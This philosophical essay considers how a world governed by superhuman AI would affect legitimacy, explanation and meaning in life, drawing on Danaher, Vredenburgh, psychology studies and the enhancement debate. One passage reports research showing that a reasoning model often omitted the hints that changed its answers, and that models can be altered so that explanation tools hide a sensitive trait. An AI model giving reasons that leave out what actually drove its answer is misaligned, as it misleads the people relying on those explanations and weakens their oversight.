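John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses the word *algocracy* for a system of government in which algorithms organise decisions and limit how people can take part in them. He doesn't mean that machines have seized power. Nor is he mainly worried about governments collecting data in secret. Ruth's brother could know exactly what information the machine has about him and still be unable to follow what it does with it. Danaher's argument is short:

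1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
3. So it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Legitimacy gives a public body the right to make people obey, and Danaher thinks it depends on both results and procedure. If only results counted, a court could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. A respectful process that did terrible harm would still be legitimate if only procedure counted. So good housing alone doesn't make the system legitimate. Danaher also thinks that to treat tenants as moral equals, a government has to let them examine the factors behind its decisions. They don't need every detail, but knowing roughly what the system is for isn't enough.

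The appeal to equality works best against a government of experts or programmers, who understand something everyone else has to accept. In Ruth's city nobody understands the policy, so the mayor is no better off than her brother. But people can be equal and still have no say. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people in general must be able to know how governing power works and to challenge it if necessary. This requirement is harder for the city to meet than equality, because nobody there understands the policy.

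Danaher doesn't conclude that people should remove the systems. Algorithms may catch more tax cheats than officials do, and with care they might be less prejudiced. He considers giving everyone a personal AI to explain the government's AI, but he doubts that this would leave people in charge. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, strong players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the program too often.

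*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) gives a more practical account of what people lose. It begins with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and execute him a year later. He never learns the charge or the court's rules, so he lacks what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, which is people's ability to tell decision-makers what they want the rules to be, plan their lives around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. She thinks powerful institutions that people can't avoid, such as courts and welfare offices, are legitimate and fair only if people have this ability.

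Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people an outline of the relevant rules, the main reasons for them, and general facts about what someone has to do to satisfy them, though she doesn't demand that they publish their code. She thinks they should also provide free experts to help, as caseworkers do for people who claim benefits. One of her examples shows that an outline can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had earned too much while claiming benefits. It calculated their fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly. Suppose a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in half a year and nothing in the other half, when she rightly claimed benefits. The algorithm would assume that she had earned 1,000 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights, and could send her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people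 could show that their debts were wrong without knowing anything else about how the program worked.

A superhuman machine wouldn't make that mistake, so correcting errors would matter less in Ruth's city. Planning would be easier too, because the machine could tell her brother exactly what to do if he wanted a flat near hers. The remaining part is having a say in the rules. Vredenburgh defends this partly because people are often the best judges of their own interests, which may not be true in a city where the machine knows them better than they know themselves. She also says people want some control over the rules that shape their lives, and a machine that guesses their wishes perfectly doesn't give them that.

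Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that a right to explanation can give people what they want from it, because the necessary explanations may be impossible to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. That would be sensible for a machine that reads X-rays, where everyone agrees on what a good outcome is, but it works less well for housing. Falling rents are good for tenants and bad for landlords, so the residents would first have to agree on what the policy should achieve.

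### Officials who only press the button

In a later paper, *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019), Danaher asks what such a world would do to people's characters. A *moral agent* takes responsibility for what she does. A *moral patient* matters morally and can receive benefits or suffer harm, but someone who is only a patient doesn't take charge of her own life. Adults are both agents and patients, but Danaher thinks their agency can weaken like an unused muscle. He mentions the film *Wall-E*, in which well-meaning robots carry fat, contented passengers around a spaceship in motorised chairs. He expects machines to take over much of people's work, then government, and then many private decisions about health and love.

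In government, he expects officials to stay in their jobs but become little more than a "rubber stamp". This might happen even to conscientious officials, not just lazy ones. Suppose the housing machine gets one decision in a thousand wrong, and a careful officer working alone gets one in twenty wrong. If each decision is a yes or a no and their mistakes are unrelated, the machine will be right about 98% of the time when they disagree. An officer who cares about the applicants should therefore approve nearly everything the machine recommends, including decisions she thinks are mistakes, unless she has information the machine lacks.

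This seems a real loss for the officer, though it needn't make her passive in the rest of her life. She can still look after her father or organise a choir. Danaher would answer that she may consult a machine about those too. But she has more reason to decide for herself at home, because her father may care that she chose what they did on Sunday, while the applicants only want the right flat.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over a whole society without any machine seizing power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on human participation. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles instead, institutions can drift away from what people want without collapsing. The changes could also reinforce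 each other. Firms that no longer need workers might use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws might speed up automation.

A city council funded by taxes on wages has to worry when residents leave. If machine-run firms paid nearly all the tax, the council could ignore a rent strike. Ruth's neighbours would still have votes, and the main question is whether those votes would influence the council when voters had nothing else to withhold. Politicians are careful not to offend retired people, who do little paid work, but this doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work was needed, because retired people live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

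Kulveit and colleagues mainly describe a danger that Ruth's city has avoided so far, since its people are well housed. The danger still matters to the residents, because people who can't follow a policy would be slow to notice if it started to serve somebody else.

### Did anyone ever understand the whole?

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, feared that machines might leave a whole civilisation unable to make sense of the world. In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), he describes hearing a speaker explain how a computer had taught itself to play Go. He wondered whether human beings might go the way of the Incas, who met a Spanish culture they found incomprehensible and awe-inspiring. He says that people explained the world through religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the nineteenth century and ideology in the twentieth. He asks what will become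 of people if machines surpass their power to explain things and societies can no longer interpret the world in terms that mean something to them. Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, sums up this fear as a technology overtaking the Enlightenment philosophy it came from.

Kissinger's own list gives some reason to doubt that this would be so bad. Medieval Christians could find meaning in a plague as God's will without claiming to know why he had sent it to their village. The Incas are also a poor comparison, because their main problem with the Spaniards was conquest and disease rather than a failure to understand them.

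Modern people also live under arrangements that nobody understands as a whole. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in 1945 that when tin becomes scarce, the people who use it only need to see the price go up, without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. Sometimes even experts struggle to understand what has happened. When American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour on 6 May 2010, regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation.

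Unlike a market, the housing machine decided that Ruth's brother should live across the river, so he can reasonably ask it for a justification, just as he could ask a landlord who turned him away. If a market priced him out of her street, that would be the result of thousands of people bidding for flats, none of whom decided where he should live. He could also deal with a market he didn't understand by haggling, finding another landlord or voting for rent control.

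The law is a closer comparison. No lawyer knows all of it, but usually some lawyer knows the part a client needs, and judges normally have to give reasons for their rulings. Yao thinks that people can rely on such systems without being experts, provided understanding is spread widely enough. Some people have to be able to build the system and others to interpret it. Those it affects need a practical way to get reasons and remedies, and caseworkers and officials need enough judgement of their own to avoid rubber-stamping its decisions. By that standard, a tax office passes if a shopkeeper can find an accountant who understands her bill, but Ruth's city fails because none of the officials her brother can talk to understands the decision. So the comparison shows only that people can live well without understanding the whole system if someone understands each part.

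### Can people trust a simple explanation?

The machine might itself explain its decisions to each person at a level he could follow. It could tell Ruth's brother that the flat near hers went to a woman who needs to live close to the hospital, and that he was next in line. AI systems now produce clear explanations of almost anything on request, unlike the driverless car Kissinger imagined, which could only say "You would not understand". But it is hard to know whether the explanations these systems give are true.

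An explanation can leave out a lot without misleading anyone. A tram map gets the distances wrong, but passengers who follow it still reach the right stop. A simple explanation of a housing decision is also good enough if people who rely on it get the right answers to the questions they care about. If the explanation the machine gave Ruth's brother is true, he would have got the flat had the woman withdrawn. He could ask an independent office to run the decision again without her application. If the machine then gave the flat to a third person, he would know that the explanation had left out something important.

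Engineers can test explanations on a larger scale. Vredenburgh describes how they build a simpler model with explicit rules, give it and the original system new cases, and compare the results. Suppose a simple rule matches the housing machine on 95% of 10,000 applications. The rule still mispredicts the machine's decision for 500 applicants, who might include every wheelchair user in the city. Even where the results match, the reasons may differ. The rule might use income while the machine uses address, and nobody would notice until the two gave different results for a rich applicant on a poor street.

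Vredenburgh also warns that a simple model could give people a misleading pseudo-explanation. She cites work by Botty Dimanov and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that engineers could alter a model so that standard tools made a sensitive trait, such as a person's sex, look unimportant to its decisions, while hardly changing the model's accuracy. Explanations can also mislead without anyone intending it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model is old by now, and answering quiz questions is different from setting housing policy, but the result shows that plausible reasons can leave out what changed the answer.

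Computer checks gave people good reason to believe the Riemann proof, but only because mathematicians agreed on how to state the hypothesis. A housing policy can't be checked this way, because the residents have no agreed statement of what a good one would be. A rival company's machine could check the first machine's explanations for lies, which would help as long as the two didn't have the same faults. If the explanations proved right wherever people could test them, people would have some reason to trust the rest. They would have less reason to trust the explanations of the hardest decisions, which are least like the cases people can test.

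The city could instead allow only policies that officials can follow and check for themselves. Whether it should depends on how much worse those policies are. Suppose the machine's best policy houses 10,000 families a year and the best one that officials can follow houses 9,700. It would be hard to tell 300 families to wait so that everyone else could understand the reasons for the policy. If the difference were three families, the city might well accept it, and could find those three somewhere else to live.

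Vredenburgh thinks that when an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, the right to explanation rules out procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. She allows vaguer explanations for benefits that people compete for. On her view, the city could let the machine choose between applicants for a prettier flat for reasons no person could follow, but it could not let the machine evict anyone for such reasons.

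### Living under providence

Believers and unbelievers have long disagreed about whether it is good to live under a wiser power whose reasons are hidden. Kahane (2011), in *Should We Want God to Exist?*, asks whether people should want there to be a God, setting aside whether there is one. Many atheists think they should, and are sorry that there isn't. Thomas Nagel disagreed, writing that he hoped there was no God because he didn't want the universe to be like that. Kahane calls this view *anti-theism* and argues that it can make sense.

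An anti-theist can object to the existence of even a perfectly good God. Such a God would know everyone's thoughts, so nobody could have complete privacy. People would be God's subordinates, and could never be fully independent or the moral equals of every other rational being. In a later paper, *If There Is a Hole, It Is Not God Shaped*, Kahane (2018) concedes that the universe science describes is rather bleak, but argues that one governed by God would also be unwelcome. He thinks the attractive parts of religion, such as cosmic justice and an afterlife, could exist without God.

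Much of this applies to the housing machine. It needs a good deal of information about its tenants, they depend on it, and it is nobody's equal. But God would have a much deeper influence on people than a machine that only gives them flats.

Someone who had built her life around independence might think that God's existence would take away its meaning. In *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, Penner develops an argument that it would be rational for such a person to prefer that God not exist, but he ends up rejecting it. One reason for caution about the argument is that people can be wrong about what makes their lives meaningful. A woman who has always prized her independence may find after an illness that she minds relying on others less than she expected. She may also find that she hates it, and nobody else should assume that she will come to accept it.

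Other people find such dependence meaningful. In the Bible, Job loses his children, his wealth and his health, and demands that God hear his case. God answers by asking where Job was when the earth was made, and never tells him why he suffered. Job withdraws his complaint. Many believers take comfort from the story because it allows them to trust that their own troubles have a place in a plan they can't see. Some readers, though, think God bullies Job into silence. Ziporyn (2025) remarks that someone who finds the idea of God appalling will struggle to explain why it stays so popular.

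Ruth's brother might trust the machine in a similar spirit and be glad that something competent was in charge. He would need less faith than Job, since he can see that rents have fallen. But Job at least got an answer from someone he worshipped, and believers usually think that God loves them. Ruth's brother may be living across the river because that slightly improves an average, and few people would find this as comforting as a loving plan. His sister, who has spent her life trying to work things out for herself, might find the same arrangement humiliating, however good the flats were. Anti-theists can only hope that God doesn't exist, but nobody has built a machine like this yet, so people can still argue about whether they want one.

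## What makes life feel meaningful, and would AI take it away?

Few people can explain how a tram works or why their pension rules changed, yet most say their lives are meaningful. In 2007 Gallup asked 137,678 people in 132 countries whether they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. On average across the countries, 91% said yes. Even in the lowest-scoring places, including Japan and France, more than 60% did. Heintzelman and King (2014), in *Life Is Pretty Meaningful*, use this and many other results to argue against writers who think modern people chronically lack meaning.

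Psychologists usually measure felt meaning by asking people to rate statements about their lives. One widely used questionnaire has five statements, such as "My life has a clear sense of purpose", which people score from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very true). Heintzelman and King found 122 average scores in 62 articles, covering 27,635 people. The overall average was 4.56, somewhat above the midpoint of 4. They report this gap as 1.0 standard deviations, but their test result implies about 0.5, probably because they used a formula for comparing two groups. If the gap is 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, about seven people in ten are above the midpoint.

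On the same questionnaire, 1,761 people facing illness, addiction, bereavement or other hardships averaged 4.80, very close to the 4.86 average for other adults. People in the worst condition may not fill in questionnaires, so the real difference could be larger.

How good this news is depends on the threshold one uses. An article in The Atlantic used a US government survey to warn that about four in ten Americans had not found a satisfying purpose in life, but called it good news that nearly 60% were happy.

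Felt meaning, then, probably doesn't depend on understanding physics or being outstanding at something, since most people who report it don't understand physics and aren't outstanding at anything. But these people lived in a world that still ran on human effort, and most of them probably had somebody who needed something from them. Ruth, the astronomer in the machine-run world, could lose that sense of being needed, so it matters which part of their lives explains the high scores.

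### Which component counts most?

In 2016 Martela and Steger separated coherence, purpose and significance (their word for mattering) on theoretical grounds. Costin and Vignoles (2020), in *Meaning is about mattering*, tested which of the three best predicts whether people find their lives meaningful. They wrote four statements about each component and four about whether life is meaningful overall. Half the statements were negative, such as "My existence is empty of meaning", so that people who tend to agree with everything wouldn't distort the results.

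Costin and Vignoles first surveyed 314 social media users, only 166 of whom finished. Mattering and purpose were both associated with felt meaning, even allowing for mood, but coherence had no clear effect of its own. Answers from a single day can't show which comes first, so they questioned two more groups twice, a month apart. Of 168 students, 126 came back, and of 442 people from an online panel, 326 did. In both groups, mattering at the start predicted felt meaning a month later, even allowing for how meaningful people had found their lives to begin with, while purpose and coherence did not.

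The effect of mattering on felt meaning was modest. If two people in the online panel started with the same felt meaning, purpose and coherence, but one scored a standard deviation higher on mattering, that person would score 0.21 standard deviations higher on felt meaning a month later. The effect on later felt meaning was 0.08 for purpose and −0.03 for coherence. Among the students, the effect of mattering was 0.22.

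Felt meaning may even contribute to coherence. Students who found life more meaningful at the start also found that it made more sense a month later. In the online panel, this pattern appeared only when the researchers analyzed coherence separately from the other components.

Coherence may still matter. A month is a short time, and nobody in these samples lived under a government of incomprehensible machines. If everyone in them already had enough coherence, differences in it might not predict meaning even if people need some coherence to find life meaningful. Coherence did predict later felt meaning among the religious members of the online panel, though that result was exploratory and only just significant.

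People also put coherence last when they judge somebody else's life. In an experiment in Martela and Steger (2023), *The role of significance relative to the other dimensions of meaning*, volunteers read about an imaginary accountant with a wife and two children. In one version he has everything under control, but he has no clear goals and doubts that his life has much value. In another, several things make his life good, but he struggles to understand what is happening around him and has nothing to aim for. In the third he has only his goals. The researchers excluded more than a third of the volunteers for failing simple checks, such as noticing that the accountant has children, which left 241 people. They rated the life that merely made sense as the least meaningful, at 2.81 out of 7. The life with value scored 3.85 and the one with goals 3.49, but the difference between those two was small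 enough to be chance.

The bewildered John Smith with good things in his life resembles a contented tenant in Ruth's city. But the readers were judging a stranger from three paragraphs. Their ratings show what people think makes a life meaningful, and living like John Smith might feel different.

### Mattering to whom?

Even if mattering predicts felt meaning best, Ruth's answers about mattering needn't change when machines take over astronomy and her work no longer makes a difference to anyone. Martela and Steger point out that all of Costin and Vignoles's statements about mattering refer to the universe or the grand scheme of things, and the universe was just as vast when her work was useful.

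In another study, of 336 people in Britain, Martela and Steger compared this cosmic mattering with the sense that one's own life is worth living. Cosmic mattering was associated with being religious and believing in an afterlife, while the sense of a life worth living was associated with self-esteem, satisfaction and belonging. A happy atheist with good friends might therefore score low on cosmic mattering but high on the sense that life is worth living.

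*Interpersonal mattering and the experience of meaning in life* (Guthrie, Maffly-Kipp and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies. In the first two, mattering to other people played an important part in felt meaning, even after accounting for purpose, coherence and mattering to the universe. In the third, an experiment, making people feel more important to others raised their felt meaning. The researchers conclude that mattering to people contributes at least as much to meaning as mattering to the universe does. This is the most relevant result for Ruth, because being unneeded at work threatens her importance to people far more directly than her importance to the universe.

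Even a trivial rejection can make life feel less meaningful for a while. In some psychology experiments, volunteers play a computer game in which the other players stop throwing them the ball. According to Heintzelman and King, people who are left out then rate their lives as less meaningful, even when a computer controls the other players. This is a little worrying for a world in which machines never need people to take part, though the effect of a few minutes' play may not last the day.

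### Which complaint would hurt?

Ruth's complaint about the universe is close to what the cosmic statements measure. If she decides she doesn't matter in the grand scheme of things, she may well find life less meaningful. Machines could make this more common if their discoveries weakened religion. In Costin and Vignoles's online panel, religious members scored higher than the others on felt meaning and all three components.

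Ignorance of physics should do very little harm. Costin and Vignoles assess coherence by asking whether a person can make sense of her own experiences, for example by seeing how past, present and future events in her life connect. A man who has never heard of dark matter can do that. Ruth might find it harder, because wanting to understand galaxies connected one decade of her life with the next, but few people are in her position.

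Government that nobody can understand affects people's own plans, but regularity may give them some of what they need even without an explanation. In an experiment by Heintzelman, King and a colleague, volunteers rated the contrast in 16 photographs of trees. Those who saw the pictures in the order of the seasons later rated their own lives as more meaningful than those who saw them in random order, though they hadn't learned anything about why seasons change. If this carries over to ordinary life, a machine that made decisions in a regular way could help people feel that their lives are meaningful without justifying any of those decisions.

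An erratic machine would be worse. Costin and Vignoles mention an experiment in which people given random feedback became more likely to see an image in a grainy picture that contained none. Tenants who think applying for flats on Tuesdays improves their chances are making much the same mistake.

Redundancy would probably hurt Ruth most if she took it to mean that she mattered to nobody. It wouldn't mean that, because her brother never valued her for her measurements. Heintzelman and King note that people name family and friends as sources of meaning ahead of purpose, significance or coherence. But Costin and Vignoles connect mattering with *generativity*, the psychologist Erik Erikson's term for concern with guiding the next generation, and with a "need to be needed", which affection alone might not meet.

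### A village without work

Around 1930 the textile factory that employed most of Marienthal, a village near Vienna, closed. The social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village and reported in 1933 that people did less than before, though they had nearly unlimited free time. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, even though borrowing had become free. Men hung around in the street and found it hard to say how they had spent the day. Women who had worked in the factory missed their wages too, but housework still filled their days.

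Marienthal is unusually relevant because a whole community lost its work at once, but it also lost its income. Families lived on small benefits that eventually ran out, and the researchers found that the families in the worst state of mind were also the poorest. The benefit rules also discouraged some of the activity that might have helped, since the authorities could stop a man's benefits if he earned a little by playing the harmonica. In Ruth's world nobody is poor, and no such rules discourage people from doing what they enjoy.

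Later research also links job loss to harm that isn't financial. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists less involvement in the community, poorer health, lower self-esteem, and a greater chance of divorce and suicide. Some of this might be milder if everyone lost their jobs together. The economist Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployment hurt people in Britain less when more of those around them, such as their partners or others in their region, were also unemployed. Presumably people feel less like failures when others are out of work too. But Marienthal still had problems even though nearly everyone there was in the same position.

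### Retirement

Retirement is a better test in one respect, because it usually takes away work but leaves people an income. Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, surveyed 558 people in Hawaii with an average age of 60. Fully retired people reported less sense of purpose than working and partly retired people, who didn't differ from each other. This fits Keynes's guess that a fifteen-hour week would be enough to keep most people contented, but it is weak evidence, because ill health can both make people stop work completely and lower their sense of purpose.

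Ayse Yemiscigil and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2021 study that followed more than 8,000 Americans, by using the ages at which people become entitled to a state pension. Reaching one of those ages makes people much more likely to retire but doesn't suddenly make them ill. They found that retirement raised people's sense of purpose, mainly among less well-off people leaving jobs they found unsatisfying. Paid work had apparently kept them from things they cared about more.

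People vary a good deal, so Ruth could be unhappy in a world that suited her neighbour. Best, Pfund and colleagues (2021) say in *Older Adults Place Greater Importance on a Purposeful Retirement* that earlier research finds a decline in purpose among some retired people but not all, and that some don't think they need a purpose in retirement.

O'Neill and colleagues treat retired people as a good example for a future without jobs. They argue that people whose identity isn't tied to employment turn to community, care, learning and nature. Retirement does show that many people can live well without paid work. But most retired people can feel that they have already done their share, and many have grandchildren to look after or a club that depends on them. A twenty-year-old in Ruth's world would begin adult life in retirement, with no career to look back on.

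O'Neill and colleagues also recommend guaranteeing people socially valuable jobs, in fields such as mental health support and education, instead of paying everyone a basic income. That could help while such work still needs people. Once machines did it better, the jobs would exist for the workers' benefit, and a therapist who knew this might not feel that she mattered to her patients.

### Rich countries and poor ones

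In 2014, the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener used the Gallup poll to compare rich and poor countries. People in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives but less likely to say that their lives had purpose or meaning. Much of the gap in meaning went away when Oishi and Diener accounted for how religious the countries were.

So wealth by itself may weaken people's sense of meaning less than the loss of religion that often comes with it. But a comparison between countries can't prove even that, because rich countries also tend to have smaller families and longer schooling. It also can't show what would happen if people had no work to do, since many people in the rich countries polled had jobs, and most of them said their lives were meaningful.

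### What has AI done to people so far?

All this evidence concerns other kinds of change. The direct evidence about AI is newer and much thinner.

O'Neill and colleagues compared how satisfying and meaningful people find 417 occupations with estimates of how easily machines could do the work. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs machines could do most easily tended to be the less satisfying ones. In the 2023 estimates, which account for language models, this pattern had weakened and perhaps reversed, and teachers, therapists and senior executives were now among those at risk. AI may therefore take over some of the work people would most like to keep, whereas factory machinery took over a lot of work they were glad to lose. But these are only estimates of what machines could do, and a teacher who uses AI to mark homework may enjoy her job more.

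In 2025, Suqing Wu and colleagues published four online experiments, with more than 3,500 participants, in which people used AI for one task and then did another without it. The tasks included writing and brainstorming. AI improved the work people did with it, but on the next task they were less motivated and more bored than people who had worked alone throughout. The effect could matter in an office, but we can learn little about Ruth from it, because the participants used AI as an assistant rather than losing to it, and the researchers measured interest in a task rather than the meaning of a life.

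In a closer test, researchers would tell some people that a machine had outdone them and others that a person had, then compare how much each group felt their work mattered. Even this wouldn't reproduce how lasting the experience would be in Ruth's world, because a volunteer who loses to a machine in an experiment can go home to a job, a garden or a sick aunt and feel useful again the same day. The mathematicians of 2026 faced something more lasting, but they were unusual in how much they cared about being first.

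In 2025 Elon University published a survey of about 300 technology experts on how AI would change people by 2035. More of them expected harm than benefit to people's identity, meaning and purpose. The experts weren't a random sample, and knowing a lot about technology doesn't make someone good at predicting how others will feel.

An older survey, reported by Alkhalifah and colleagues in 2024, had much more dramatic results. More than nine in ten of its 300 respondents in Saudi Arabia felt AI-related anxiety about meaninglessness, and even more reported a fear of death. The survey was an online form, so people who were already worried may have been more likely to reply, and 300 volunteers can't represent a country. It is also reasonable to suspect the questions when nearly everybody agrees with such alarming statements. The survey is best read as a record of how some people felt soon after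 ChatGPT appeared.

### Would people get used to it?

Most people who have lost something to a machine lost it recently, and people often recover from losses they expected never to get over. Unemployment is a partial exception. A 2004 study that followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years found that people who lost their jobs became less satisfied with life and, on average, recovered only partly, even after finding new work. If the sense that life is meaningful follows the same pattern, some people of Ruth's age might never fully get over becoming redundant.

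Their great-grandchildren would no more regret losing astronomy to machines than most people now regret not spinning their own wool. If they had never expected to discover anything themselves, they wouldn't feel cheated when machines made the discoveries.

But a person can need something without ever having had it. A child who grows up in an institution where nobody pays her any attention suffers from the lack of her parents' love, even though she never had it. If people need to matter to somebody, a generation that mattered to nobody would be unhappy even if it didn't know what earlier generations had enjoyed. So whether people born later find their lives meaningful should depend less on whether they remember work than on whether anyone particularly wants them around. Capable machines would leave people plenty of time for friends, but if the machines were very charming, people might have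 fewer reasons to make any.

If people in a world run by superhuman AI average 6 out of 7 on the questionnaire a hundred years from now, that would be enough to establish that their lives feel meaningful to them, even if their great-grandparents would have hated to live that way.

It would leave open whether their lives *were* meaningful. People can adapt to a loss by finding something else worth doing or by ceasing to want very much, and they might answer a questionnaire the same way in either case. The difference would matter to an objectivist and to Susan Wolf.

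Some families in Marienthal had adapted in the second way. The researchers described the largest group as resigned. These families had no plans or hopes for the future and had given up wanting almost anything beyond necessities. They also kept their homes in order, looked after their children and felt fairly content, so they might have reported few problems on a questionnaire.

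## Could changing human minds restore understanding or purpose?

The resigned families of Marienthal adapted without technology. People who were unhappy in a machine-run world could use technology to change themselves deliberately. They might become intelligent enough to follow what the machines were doing, or alter their feelings so that life seemed meaningful whatever the machines did. These changes have different aims, so either could work even if the other failed.

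### Keeping up with the machines

In a 2005 passage that Stewart quotes, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that technical progress would become too fast for "unenhanced human intelligence" to follow. Kurzweil thinks people should therefore enhance their intelligence. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, he expects robots the size of red blood cells to enter the brain through its capillaries in the late 2030s and wirelessly connect its top layer to artificial neurons in the cloud. Skull size would then no longer limit human intelligence, which he thinks could grow a millionfold by 2045.

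He sees this as a continuation of what people have done since an ancestor first used a stick to reach a higher branch. One advantage over better teaching is that Ruth's machines wouldn't have to simplify anything for her. Extra speed and memory would be enough if Deutsch is right that people can in principle understand whatever any mind can. If McGinn is right, she would also need new brain parts that could form concepts no human has had.

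Today's brain implants are a long way from restoring either understanding or purpose. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. It lets him move a cursor by thinking, which is far from what people in Silicon Valley call "the merge", the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one (Vance, *The Merge*). *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has the nerve disease ALS, has used another implant to communicate more than 1.9 million words in nearly two years, at about 56 words a minute. Paradromics (2026), a rival company, says that its first participant talked to her grandchildren on the phone. One Neuralink user has given orders to an AI agent by thought, though Chip's *Neuralink połączył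 mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company hasn't published figures for speed or accuracy.

In November 2026 the US regulator let Neuralink start a larger trial, but it hasn't approved the implant for sale (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). These devices can transform a paralysed person's life, but they carry words and intentions out of the brain, and Kurzweil's plan needs something that puts understanding into it.

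### Would she still care about galaxies?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) that people should refuse most of what Kurzweil offers. He accepts some *moderate enhancement*, which improves an ability to a level that is possible, or nearly possible, for humans now. *Radical enhancement* goes far beyond that level, and he thinks it would cut people off from what they value.

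Agar's argument depends on what he calls veridical engagement, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014) defines as being able to imagine, more or less accurately, doing an activity oneself. A club player can read Garry Kasparov's notes on a game and follow his plans, because Kasparov was once about as good as the club player is now. Nobody can imagine examining 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did. Agar thinks this is why people still watch human champions and ignore contests between computers. If he is right, Ruth has little reason to want a mind whose achievements mean nothing to her. The upgraded Ruth might also find her old catalogue as dull as a list of numbers from one to ten. Agar admits that she might discover new pleasures, as children do when they grow up, but he thinks people should choose by the values they have now.

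Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this explains what interests people without showing what ought to interest them. The sceptical review *Truly Human Enhancement*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds that people who found today's problems too easy could look for harder ones. It also notes that the Romans saw early Christians much as Agar sees enhanced people, as converts to an alien set of values. Agar's argument seems weakest for someone like Ruth, who already wants to understand galaxies. The upgrade would serve that value, though it might damage others, such as her enjoyment of her brother's company.

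Refusing enhancement has a drawback too. Agar himself expects that unenhanced scientists would recognise the authority of enhanced science but understand none of it. If Ruth turned down the upgrade, she might understand her enhanced colleagues no better than she understands the machines.

### Ruth's upgrade, one stage at a time

The philosopher Susan Schneider has a different doubt. In *Mind design*, an extract from her book *Artificial You* (2019), she warns that after too many changes to the mind "the person who remains may not even be you". She imagines a shop in 2045, the Centre for Mind Design, where customers can buy a chip for savant-level arithmetic or for the meditative states of a Zen master. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) adds a package called Merge, which gradually augments all of a customer's mental functions and transfers them to the cloud over five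 years.

Suppose Ruth buys something like Merge. In the first year she gets an implant that lets her look things up by thinking. It works like a very convenient phone, and she loses nothing except perhaps some quiet. But it only gives her answers, so she doesn't understand galaxies any better.

In the second year, the clinic improves Ruth's memory and attention so that she can keep a thousand chapters in mind at once. She can then follow explanations whose only difficulty was their length. On most views she is still Ruth, since an astonishing memory doesn't make someone a different person. This might be enough for her to understand the Riemann proof, which seems to use only concepts that people already have.

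In the third year she gets artificial neurons that form new concepts, and she finally understands why galaxies rotate as they do. The loss Agar describes could begin here, because she can't tell her brother what she thinks about all day, and he seems to take an age to tell a joke.

By the end of the fourth year, the added neurons do 99% of her thinking. If the clinic temporarily switched them off, she might not be able to say anything sensible about the theory. The whole system understands galaxies, but it's no longer clear that the woman who wanted to understand them does. She could reply that nobody would understand anything with most of their brain switched off, and that the new neurons are as much hers as the old ones. This reply is fair if the old and new neurons work together as closely as the parts of a brain do, but weak if the new ones do the astronomy by themselves and send her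 the conclusions.

In the fifth year, the clinic replaces Ruth's original brain cells and moves everything to the cloud. Whether she survives depends on what a person is. According to brain-based materialism, a person is her brain and body, so Ruth dies. On the psychological continuity view, she can survive if her memories, beliefs and character continue. If she is a soul, she survives only if her soul is transferred too. If selves don't exist, there was no self for the procedure to destroy.

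Kurzweil favours a version of the second view, comparing himself to the pattern that water makes as it flows past rocks. Schneider replies, in an extract in Nautilus, with an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The scan works, but he is still in the scanner with his tumour, and somebody else has his memories and his future. Both have the same pattern and they can't both be Jake, so Schneider concludes that having the right pattern isn't enough to make someone Jake. Replacing Ruth's brain slowly would avoid leaving a second Ruth, unless the clinic kept her old cells and reassembled them.

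Going slowly doesn't make the total change small, either. If each of 60 monthly changes preserved 98% of her outlook and concerns, she would have about 30% of them at the end, without ever waking up feeling like a stranger. A woman of fifty also has little in common with the six-year-old she used to be, and few people regard growing up as a kind of death. But a six-year-old can see from the adults around her roughly what she will become.

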